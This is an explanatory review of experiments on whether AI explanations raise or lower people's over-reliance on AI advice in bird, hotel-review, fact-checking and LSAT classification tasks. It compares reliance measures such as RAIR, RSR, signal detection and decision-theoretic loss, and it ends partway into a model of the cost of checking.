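# Do AI explanations increase or reduce over-reliance? Experiments on image and text classification

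## How the experiments work and how over-reliance is counted

People now make many decisions with the help of an AI system's suggestion. A doctor reads a scan that software has already marked, or a moderator reviews a post that a classifier has labeled. The person makes the final decision. The hope is that the person and the AI together will be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementary performance. That depends on appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

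Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways of showing why a system gave its answer, have long hoped that explanations would help people catch mistakes by exposing weak reasoning. But an explanation may also make a suggestion look more competent, even when the explanation is poor. Some experiments have found that explanations reduced over-reliance, others that they increased it, and others that they made no difference. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences between tasks, but some comes from how researchers run the trials and what they count as over-reliance.

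### A bird and a hotel review

Most of these experiments use classification tasks, in which participants sort items into a fixed set of categories. Birds are a common choice because most people find it hard to name a species, and researchers can make the task harder by choosing species that look alike. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a typical experiment of this kind with 274 participants.

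In each trial, the participant sees a photograph of a bird and one reference picture for each possible species. This is a multiclass task, meaning it has three or more possible answers. The participant names the species and rates their confidence on a five-point scale. The AI then suggests a species. One group sees only this suggestion, and the other groups also see an explanation. The participant looks at everything again, keeps or changes their answer, and gives a new confidence rating. The AI is right on 7 of the 12 trials, a rate the researchers chose to match people's accuracy in pilot tests. The researchers tell participants only that the AI does about as well as an average person. Participants do not learn their own score until the end, so they cannot use it to work out how good the AI is.

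The standard text task is a binary choice: the participant reads a hotel review and decides whether a real guest wrote it or it is fake. The reviews come from a public collection that pairs genuine reviews with fakes that crowd workers wrote for the purpose, so the correct answer is known. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this task with 200 people, who each judged 16 reviews after two practice rounds. For each review, participants first read the plain text, chose "fake" or "genuine" and rated their confidence. One group then read a single line with the AI's prediction. The other group read the same line and saw the review again with some of its words highlighted. Both groups then answered a second time.

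Two features of the hotel task affect how its results should be read. The classifier that gives the advice is 86% accurate on the whole collection, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those each participant saw. Wrong advice is therefore far more common in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use. People are also bad at the task. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), which describes a similar trial with 302 people and 24 reviews, puts unaided human accuracy at 55%, barely above chance. Participants who doubt the AI therefore have little knowledge to check it against, whereas the bird task gives them reference pictures to help.

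### What counts as an explanation

Feature-based explanations, such as the highlighting in the hotel trial, mark the words or image regions that most influenced the AI's prediction. Three methods produce most of these explanations.

- LIME removes parts of the item again and again, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The weights in that simple model indicate how much each part mattered.
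- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. It treats each word or pixel as a player and the prediction as the payoff.
- Grad-CAM works on image-recognition networks. It measures how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to each region in a late layer of the network, and displays the result as a heat map over the picture.

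Schemmer and colleagues used LIME, with colours to show which way each word moved the prediction and three shades to show how much. The words LIME highlights can look strange to a reader. In Haduong and Smith's interface, it marked the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review, while participants said they had looked at typos, punctuation and how specific the review was.

An example-based explanation shows similar items from the AI's training data. The bird experiment used the two training photographs whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being classified. Casolin and colleagues omitted the species names because the names would have given this group information that the group with SHAP highlighting did not have.

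A natural-language explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer in sentences. Haduong and Smith had ChatGPT write theirs, in fewer than 50 words each. In one, ChatGPT called a review deceptive because it "overly praises the hotel without mentioning any potential downsides". The label came from a separate, much simpler classifier, and Haduong and Smith asked ChatGPT to explain why the review had that label. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent case for the opposite label. Such an explanation is an argument for the AI's answer and has no connection to how the AI reached it, whereas LIME and SHAP at least approximate what the classifier did.

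### From one answer to two

The simplest way to measure over-reliance needs only one answer per trial, which the participant gives with the AI's suggestion already on the screen:

Over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

The simple measure can overcount over-reliance because people sometimes make the same mistake as the AI on their own. If a participant would have called a fake review genuine anyway, and the AI also calls it genuine, the measure counts this as over-reliance although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI led a competent person into an error or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

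Their remedy is the judge-advisor design, in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Both trials described above follow it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to earlier studies of how people take advice from other people. Recording the first answer lets researchers sort each trial into one of eight combinations, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong.

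The last column of the table counts these combinations for an invented participant in the bird task. The AI is right on 7 of the 12 trials. On those 7, the participant's first answer is wrong on 3, and they switch to the AI's answer on 1 of the 3. On the 5 trials where the AI is wrong, the participant's first answer is right on 3, and they keep it on 2 of the 3. On the remaining 2 trials, the participant first picks the same wrong species as the AI and stays with it. The three columns before the last follow Casolin and colleagues' comparison of terms. "Technology dominance" is the framework that Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) use in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to study how far an AI system sways human judgment, for better or worse.

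| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Simple measure | Judge-advisor measures | Technology dominance | Trials in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 2 |
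| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 2 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 4 |

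The terminology can be misleading. The dominance framework uses "beneficial over-reliance" for when a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, which others regard as the right thing to do.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If someone says "sparrow", the AI says "sparrow" and the person says "sparrow" again, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses this limit. When there are many species to choose from, the two wrong answers may differ, which cannot happen in a binary task. Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from the remaining four rows. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was first right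 and the AI wrong.

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases first wrong with right advice

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer / all cases first right with wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The participant in the example has a RAIR of 1/3 and an RSR of 2/3. Schemmer and colleagues keep the two measures separate because a single score would not show which one had changed.

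Cabitza and colleagues work with the same outcomes but use odds ratios. For what they call automation bias, the harmful half of dominance, write DOR for the number of cases of detrimental over-reliance, BSR for the number of cases of beneficial self-reliance, and N for all cases in which the AI gave advice:

Automation bias = (DOR / (N − DOR)) ÷ (BSR / (N − BSR))

A value above 1 means that people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them. In the example, the value is (1/11) ÷ (2/10), or about 0.45. The value is above 1 exactly when RSR is below one half, so the two measures always agree on which outcome was more common. Unlike RSR, though, this value also depends on trials with no disagreement, because N includes them. Twelve more trials on which the participant and the AI were both right would raise it from 0.45 to 0.48, even though the participant's response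 to wrong advice had not changed. A companion ratio for people wrongly ignoring good advice has the same form, with detrimental self-reliance replacing DOR and beneficial over-reliance replacing BSR. In the example, it is 2.2.

Two further measures appear often. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the AI's, whether the AI is right or wrong, and the error recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong cases in which the person's final answer is correct. All of them describe the same twelve trials:

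| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (simple measure) | 3 of 5 wrong suggestions accepted | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 2 of 7 right suggestions rejected | 29% |
| Agreement | 8 of 12 final answers match the AI's | 67% |
| Error recovery rate | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| RAIR | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| RSR | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Accuracy after advice | 7 of 12 | 58% |

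The advice led this person to correct one answer and get another wrong, so their accuracy did not change. They accept most of the AI's errors on the simple measure, but RSR counts only the errors that could have lowered their accuracy, and they resist most of those.

The simple measure is a poor guide to how much harm AI advice does, but it is tolerable for comparing two groups who get the same advice. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers randomly assign people to see one or not. Both groups should then make about the same number of mistakes that match the AI's by coincidence. These mistakes raise measured over-reliance in both groups and make the difference between them harder to detect, but they do not by themselves create a difference.

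The judge-advisor design also has a drawback, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They found that participants who first answered alone relied on the AI to a degree closer to the ideal than participants who saw its prediction from the start. Answering first therefore changes how people rely on the AI, so an explanation's effect in a two-step experiment may not carry over to software that shows its suggestion at once.

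### Pooling cases or averaging people

Researchers can compute RAIR and RSR by pooling all participants' cases or by averaging each participant's ratio, and the results can differ. Suppose a second participant is initially wrong on 6 of the 7 trials where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on 5 of those 6. Their RAIR is 5/6, while the first participant's is 1/3. Pooling the cases gives 6 switches out of 9, or 67%. Averaging the two ratios gives 58%.

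Pooling gives more weight to participants with more eligible cases. For RAIR, these are the weaker participants, whose initial answers are wrong more often, and for RSR they are the stronger ones. Casolin and colleagues point out that this lets differences in skill affect a measure meant to capture reliance. If the group with explanations happened to include more weak participants who readily switch, its pooled RAIR would be higher even if the explanations had no effect. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate each participant's score and then average the scores.

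RSR is undefined (0 divided by 0) for participants with no eligible cases, such as those who were never right at first when the AI was wrong. Casolin and colleagues give these participants 50%, to represent neither good nor bad reliance, which pulls group averages towards 50%. If one participant in ten has no eligible cases and the other participants average 80%, the reported average is 77%. Participants who do have eligible cases may have only two or three, as in the example, where one different click would have changed RSR from 67% to 33% or 100%.

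### Accepting more advice and judging it better

Suppose that people accept 70% of the AI's correct suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones without explanations, and 80% and 50% with explanations. Over-reliance has risen by ten points and under-reliance has fallen by ten. People accept more suggestions of both kinds, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so their discrimination, or ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, has not improved.

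Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things formally. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice-taking with one parameter for the ability to discriminate and another for a general tendency to accept or reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for someone checking AI output for errors. Carried over to advice, with H for the share of right suggestions accepted, F for the share of wrong ones accepted and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, they are:

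d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a lean towards accepting. In the invented case, d′ rises slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84, because of the curve's shape, while c falls from −0.14 to −0.42. Nearly all of the change is therefore in the willingness to accept. With only five wrong suggestions per person, observed rates of 0 or 1 are common and make z infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count and combine several items.

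Whether the extra acceptance does any harm depends on how good the AI is. In a binary task, where rejecting a wrong suggestion means giving the right answer, the figures above work out like this:

| AI is right on | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of items | 63% | 59% |
| 50% of items | 65% | 65% |
| 80% of items | 68% | 74% |

Explanations may lead people to accept the AI's answers more often, by the same amount whether the answers are right or wrong. This change can look like a failure, a null result or a success, depending on the AI's accuracy, which the experimenter chose. In the hotel trial, the AI was right on half the reviews, so the change would not affect people's accuracy. In an experiment with a strong AI, it would raise their accuracy and make it look as if explanations had improved their judgment.

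In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants corrected it about as often with explanations as without (37.7% against 40.0% in one comparison). The effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice in either comparison, and the paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The data do not rule out some harm, because the confidence interval for the change in the odds of correcting a wrong suggestion runs from a fall of about 30% to a rise of 20%.

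There is also a best level of willingness to accept the AI's suggestions, and it is rarely neutral. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* derives it from how often the AI is right and how harmful it is to accept a wrong suggestion or reject a right one. If the AI is right four times out of five and both mistakes are equally harmful, a person should reject a suggestion only on evidence at least four times as likely to appear when the suggestion is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 7 times out of 12, evidence 1.4 times as likely is enough. On this account, over-reliance means checking too leniently for the stakes, so a person can accept a fair number of wrong answers and still be checking as strictly as they should.

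### Objections to the common measures

Guo and colleagues criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it grades people by how each case turned out, which they could not know when they decided. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person who cannot spot its errors is right 60% of the time, the person's best policy is to accept all of the AI's advice. The simple measure would then record 100% over-reliance, even though the person could not have done better. Guo and colleagues also describe a contradiction in how researchers interpret their results. When a person with AI help does better than alone but worse than the AI by itself, the natural conclusion is that they relied on the AI too little. Yet in a case-by-case count of the same data, most of the loss often comes from wrong advice that the person accepted, which is over-reliance.

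Their alternative starts from the reliance level, which is the proportion of the time that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. They compare this with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information, and measure shortfalls in points scored. The total shortfall is made up of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

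The bird participant's results illustrate the arithmetic, if the ideal, perfectly rational chooser is assumed to know the right answers in hindsight. The participant and the AI disagree on 6 trials, and the AI is right on 3 of them. The ideal chooser would side with the AI on those 3 and finish with 10 right answers out of 12. The participant sided with the AI in 2 of the 6 disagreements and finished with 7. Someone who also switched only twice, but on the best occasions, would finish with 9, so 1 of the 3 lost points is reliance loss and 2 are discrimination loss. By this measure the participant under-relies on the AI, following it in a third of the disagreements when the ideal chooser follows it in half, despite having accepted 60% of its errors on the simple measure.

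Applying the method to published data changes how the results are explained. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and explanations made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but they find that this reduced performance very little. The large loss was in discrimination, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from over-reliance or from discrimination. In a 2019 hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by consulting their own judgment. Such an experiment can hardly detect complementary performance, with or without explanations.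 It did show that the discrimination loss was smaller when people were told the AI's accuracy than when they were shown a heat map of important words.

The framework treats every final answer as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, so it does not cover people who switch to a third answer. The rational benchmark is also hard to estimate when every item is a unique text. Guo and colleagues use an estimate that leans towards hindsight, as the bird example does, and check it against a more cautious one. A benchmark with hindsight assumes that people could have spotted the AI's errors. Where they could not, part of what the method counts as discrimination loss was unavoidable.

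Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used the simple view, ten used RAIR and RSR or close variants, and two used the dominance framework. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported agreement, and eight reported how often people switched to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis object that none of those three measures can be used to tell whether people followed the AI when they should have. They also find that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance, which makes the trade-off between the two easy to miss. Almost all the experiments treat reliance as fixed, they add, although it may change as a person gets to know a system.

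Over-reliance still has no settled definition, and their own paper uses two. In its main table, over-reliance means ending up wrong after wrong advice. In its appendix, the formula counts right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides by all initial disagreements. For the bird participant, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 17%. Schemmer and colleagues define over-reliance as 1 minus RSR, which gives 33%.

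## The view that explanations increase over-reliance

Some researchers argue that people are more likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestion when it comes with an explanation, even if the explanation is not deceptive or bad. They base this argument on how people treat advice when they have many cases to get through and little reason to study each one.

### How an explanation could lower someone's guard

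*To Trust or to Think* (2021) gives a heuristic account of over-reliance based on dual-process theory, the idea in psychology that people can judge quickly and intuitively or slowly and analytically. On this account, people rarely analyse each AI suggestion together with its explanation. Instead, they form rules of thumb about when to follow the AI and apply them across cases.

If the AI in the hotel task calls a fake review genuine and highlights a dozen words, the highlighting makes it look as though the system has analyzed the review in detail, so the person takes it as a sign of competence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which the mere presence of explanations raised people's trust in an AI, and one in which this happened regardless of the explanation's quality.

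The highlighted words also support "genuine", while nothing on the screen supports "fake". If the words match what the person already thought, the person takes them as confirmation. If they conflict with it, Fok and Weld argue, people often find it easier to explain the conflict away than to look into it. The person then feels surer than if they had seen only the word "genuine", and has less reason to reread the review.

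If this is right, explanations should make people accept both right and wrong suggestions more often, because people following a rule of thumb pay little attention to the particular case. They should also feel more confident and check less. Over-reliance should fall when people are made to think, and *To Trust or to Think* tested this with 199 people. Three designs that pushed participants to engage with the explanations reduced over-reliance compared with two simpler kinds of explainable AI. The benefit was larger for people who like effortful thinking. These results fit the account, but the other comparison group had no AI at all, so they do not show that explanations caused the over-reliance.

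Guo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a perfectly rational person who has the item and the AI's suggestion would decide the same way with or without an explanation derived from the two. Explanations can therefore help or harm people's decisions only because people miss information or fail to work out what it implies.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

The standard evidence on text comes from the experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The paper starts from a weakness in several earlier experiments, which had found that explanations improved people's accuracy but used an AI far more accurate than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have raised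 their scores just by following the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI did about as well as people. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of them, and people working alone in pilot tests had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. The third task was 20 four-option questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI scored 65% and people 67%. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% right, a score no one could get by just following the AI.

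They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants saw the AI's suggestion from the start and learned after every item whether their answer was right. The comparison group saw the suggestion and a score for the AI's confidence. The other groups saw these and an explanation as well, which came in several forms:

- One-sided explanations supported only the AI's answer. In the review tasks, these were LIME highlights.
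- Two-sided explanations also supported the runner-up answer, with a second colour for the words on that side.
- Adaptive explanations were two-sided when the AI's confidence was low and one-sided otherwise. For the reviews, one of the researchers also made a version by hand, picking a short phrase for each side.

Bansal and colleagues found no automatic way to produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so people wrote all of them. The preparation book contained justifications for the correct options, which one of the researchers condensed to at most two sentences each. For the wrong options, they wrote supporting arguments in the same tone and of similar length. Participants who got wrong advice therefore read a competent argument for it.

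In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, no form of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the AI's confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% unaided, 89% with the confidence score and 88% with one-sided explanations. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They note that this agrees with psychological research in which people's explanations persuaded listeners even when the explanations were wrong.

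The result for book reviews was the opposite. When the AI was wrong, people with one-sided explanations were 5% more accurate than people with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the AI's errors on books were mostly on reviews that people found easy. Participants who saw it miss something obvious may have learned to discount it, even when the highlights were convincing. The paper reports significance tests for overall accuracy, but not separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

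Over-reliance can rise substantially without changing the overall score much, because each participant in the review tasks saw 42 right suggestions and only 8 wrong ones. Suppose that without explanations people accept 94% of the right suggestions and 37% of the wrong ones, which gives the 89% accuracy of the beer task. If explanations made people readier to accept suggestions but did not change d′, their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, the acceptance rates might become 96% and 45%. Over-reliance would then rise by eight points, while accuracy would rise only to 89.4%. The beer result could therefore occur even if people did not become worse at telling right advice from wrong. They already accept nearly all the right suggestions, so a greater readiness to accept mostly affects the wrong ones.

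Participants' comments after the task fit the idea that people seldom use explanations to check the AI. Of the 409 comments that Bansal and colleagues coded, 138 mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 described using it to test the AI's reasoning. Another 29 said it helped them skim. However, a quarter of participants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's answer, and 22% mostly ignored it.

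The results with adaptive explanations give some support to the claim that one-sidedness matters. When the AI was unsure and the screen showed the case for both answers, people agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

This experiment tested an outdated kind of AI, a fine-tuned classifier that could not write reasons for its answers, whereas today's language models give reasons without being asked. The pattern the experiment found is still common background in the field. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites it as a reason to expect that explanations can raise acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

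### When ChatGPT argues for the wrong answer

Fluent prose could make the problem worse, since a language model can produce a plausible argument for almost anything. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this on fact-checking. They recruited 80 people, 16 for each of five conditions, and gave each person 20 claims to judge true or false. Crowd workers had written the claims to fool other people, and the evidence for checking them was in Wikipedia. For each claim, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and generated a short paragraph on whether the claim was true and why. Its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

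The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly, according to whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

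When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, which suggests that they did not suspect an error. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. People who did catch an error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

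These are the most dramatic figures in favour of the view, but the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the over-reliance. The explanation group saw ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons together, and the comparison group saw neither. A verdict of "false" without reasons might have misled people just as often. The sample of wrong verdicts is also small, at about four per participant. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 78%, compared with the explanation group's 74%, so a good deal of trust was warranted.

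Compared with ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, showing people arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where the verdict was right. People who read both sides gave ChatGPT's answer much less often, but were hardly any better at telling when it was right. If we count an answer as acceptance whenever it matches ChatGPT's verdict, even for the group that saw both sides and no single verdict, the averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.74 for the ordinary explanation and 0.76 for the two-sided one.

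### Bare answers, reasons and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) make the comparison missing from Si and colleagues' study. They told 308 people about a fictional language model named Theta, described as similar to ChatGPT. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had got these questions right. Theta's answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or give them feedback.

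The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations by asking it why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
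| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement in every comparison. Without sources, they raised agreement with wrong answers by only 4.6 points. That increase alone could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about six points either way. Averaging the rows with and without sources gives a more precise estimate. On average, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 8.8 points and agreement with wrong answers by 6.7 points, give or take five.

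Kim and colleagues also measured several steps of the proposed mechanism. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. With explanations and no sources, the average was 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so participants found right and wrong answers about equally well justified. Without explanations, both ratings were below 3. Some participants seem to have treated an explanation as a sign of reliability, and 28 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it gave no explanation. Explanations also raised participants' confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7.

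The evidence that people then check less is weaker. The share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question about a wrong answer dropped from 65% to 28%, which fits the account well. But people did not spend less time on questions with explanations, and they clicked on sources only slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people could hardly have clicked less, since 189 of the 308 never opened a source.

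Participants sometimes read the explanations critically. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" and then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Still, the gap suggests that people respond to more than the presence of an explanation.

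### More persuasive explanations

If explanations mislead because they are persuasive, more persuasive ones should mislead more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half read short profiles of adults from census data and predicted whether each earned above a certain income. The other half predicted whether students would pass a class. Every participant saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and made 20 judgments, with feedback after each.

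A quarter of the participants in each task saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw an explanation from the model, which had been prompted to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. The researchers kept only profiles for which the model made the same prediction under all three prompts, so that only the explanations differed between groups. The model was right on roughly 67% to 76% of the profiles, depending on the task and the prompt.

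Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Moderately persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance dropped back with the extreme version. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. The result suggests that a plain account of the reasons is enough to raise acceptance. This fits the idea that people take explanations as signs of competence better than the idea that they yield to the strongest argument.

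In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. About 23% of participants with persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% in the other two groups, though the difference was not significant. People also took much longer to respond after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared, so they were not accepting the answer at a glance.

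### Poorer judgment or readier acceptance

Kim and colleagues, like Marusich and colleagues, compared AI answers that came with explanations to AI answers alone, so the extra acceptance they found comes from the explanations. Bansal and colleagues used a harder test, because their comparison group could already use the AI's confidence score to decide when to doubt the AI. Together, the three experiments make a good case that explanations can raise acceptance of wrong advice, but the case that explanations make people worse at telling wrong advice from right is much weaker.

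In the experiment with Theta, explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, and d′ computed from the averaged rates stays close to zero with or without them. The experiment could detect a change in discrimination, because links to sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between those effects was statistically clear. Explanations had no such effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found no measurable effect on discrimination, although acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the LSAT data gives no evidence of poorer discrimination either.

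The best evidence for poorer discrimination is the exploratory result of Marusich and colleagues. The lack of any gain in accuracy adds little support, because the expected gain from following a mostly correct AI more often is tiny. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people become five percentage points more likely to accept any given suggestion, their accuracy rises by two points, which an experiment with 40 people per group could easily miss.

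An LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a clear counterexample. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations by a language model raised acceptance of right advice from 62.5% to 89.2% and the error recovery rate from 27.5% to 47.5%. If the explanations had only made people more willing to accept advice in general, both rates would not have risen.

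The effect of accepting an AI's answers more readily depends on how accurate the AI is and on the person's task. Theta was wrong half the time, yet its explanations did not lower participants' overall accuracy, which was 48.6% without explanations and 49.6% with them. If explanations shifted participants' answers in the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by about seven percentage points. Participants who had heard that Theta resembled ChatGPT had some reason to expect accuracy closer to that level.

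Average accuracy is a weak defence of explanations, though, when the person's job is to catch rare mistakes. Bansal and colleagues worry about settings such as medical diagnosis, where law or ethics requires a human decision. If explanations reassure a doctor into agreeing with the AI more often, the doctor is still formally in charge but protects the hospital less against the AI's mistakes. Accepting more wrong advice is harmful there, even if the doctor can tell right advice from wrong as well as before.

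The heuristic account is most convincing when people can't easily check what they read. Highlighted words do not settle whether a review is fake, and a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar fact is hard to judge without looking the fact up. Fok and Weld accept that explanations often lead to unwarranted trust, but they attribute this to the difficulty of checking. They contrast such cases with mazes, where a highlighted path lets a person see at once whether the AI's answer is right.

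## The view that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. People turn down poor suggestions from software when the outcome matters to them. For example, they rarely pick the suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. In the researchers' view, people accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, so an explanation that makes checking easy enough should reduce over-reliance.

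### Checking as a choice

The idea comes from behavioural economics, where researchers treat mental effort as a cost that people weigh, often without noticing, against what they stand to gain. Someone who gets an AI's suggestion can accept it, ignore it and work alone, or check it with the help of the explanation. They take whichever option seems to offer the best return. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, and a simple version in symbols looks like this:

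Value of accepting = a × R

Value of working alone = p × R − w

Value of checking = q × R − k

Here R is the reward for a right answer, and a, p and q are the chances of being right after accepting, working alone or checking. The effort of working alone is w, the effort of checking is k, and accepting takes no effort. Checking is better than accepting when:

(q − a) × R > k

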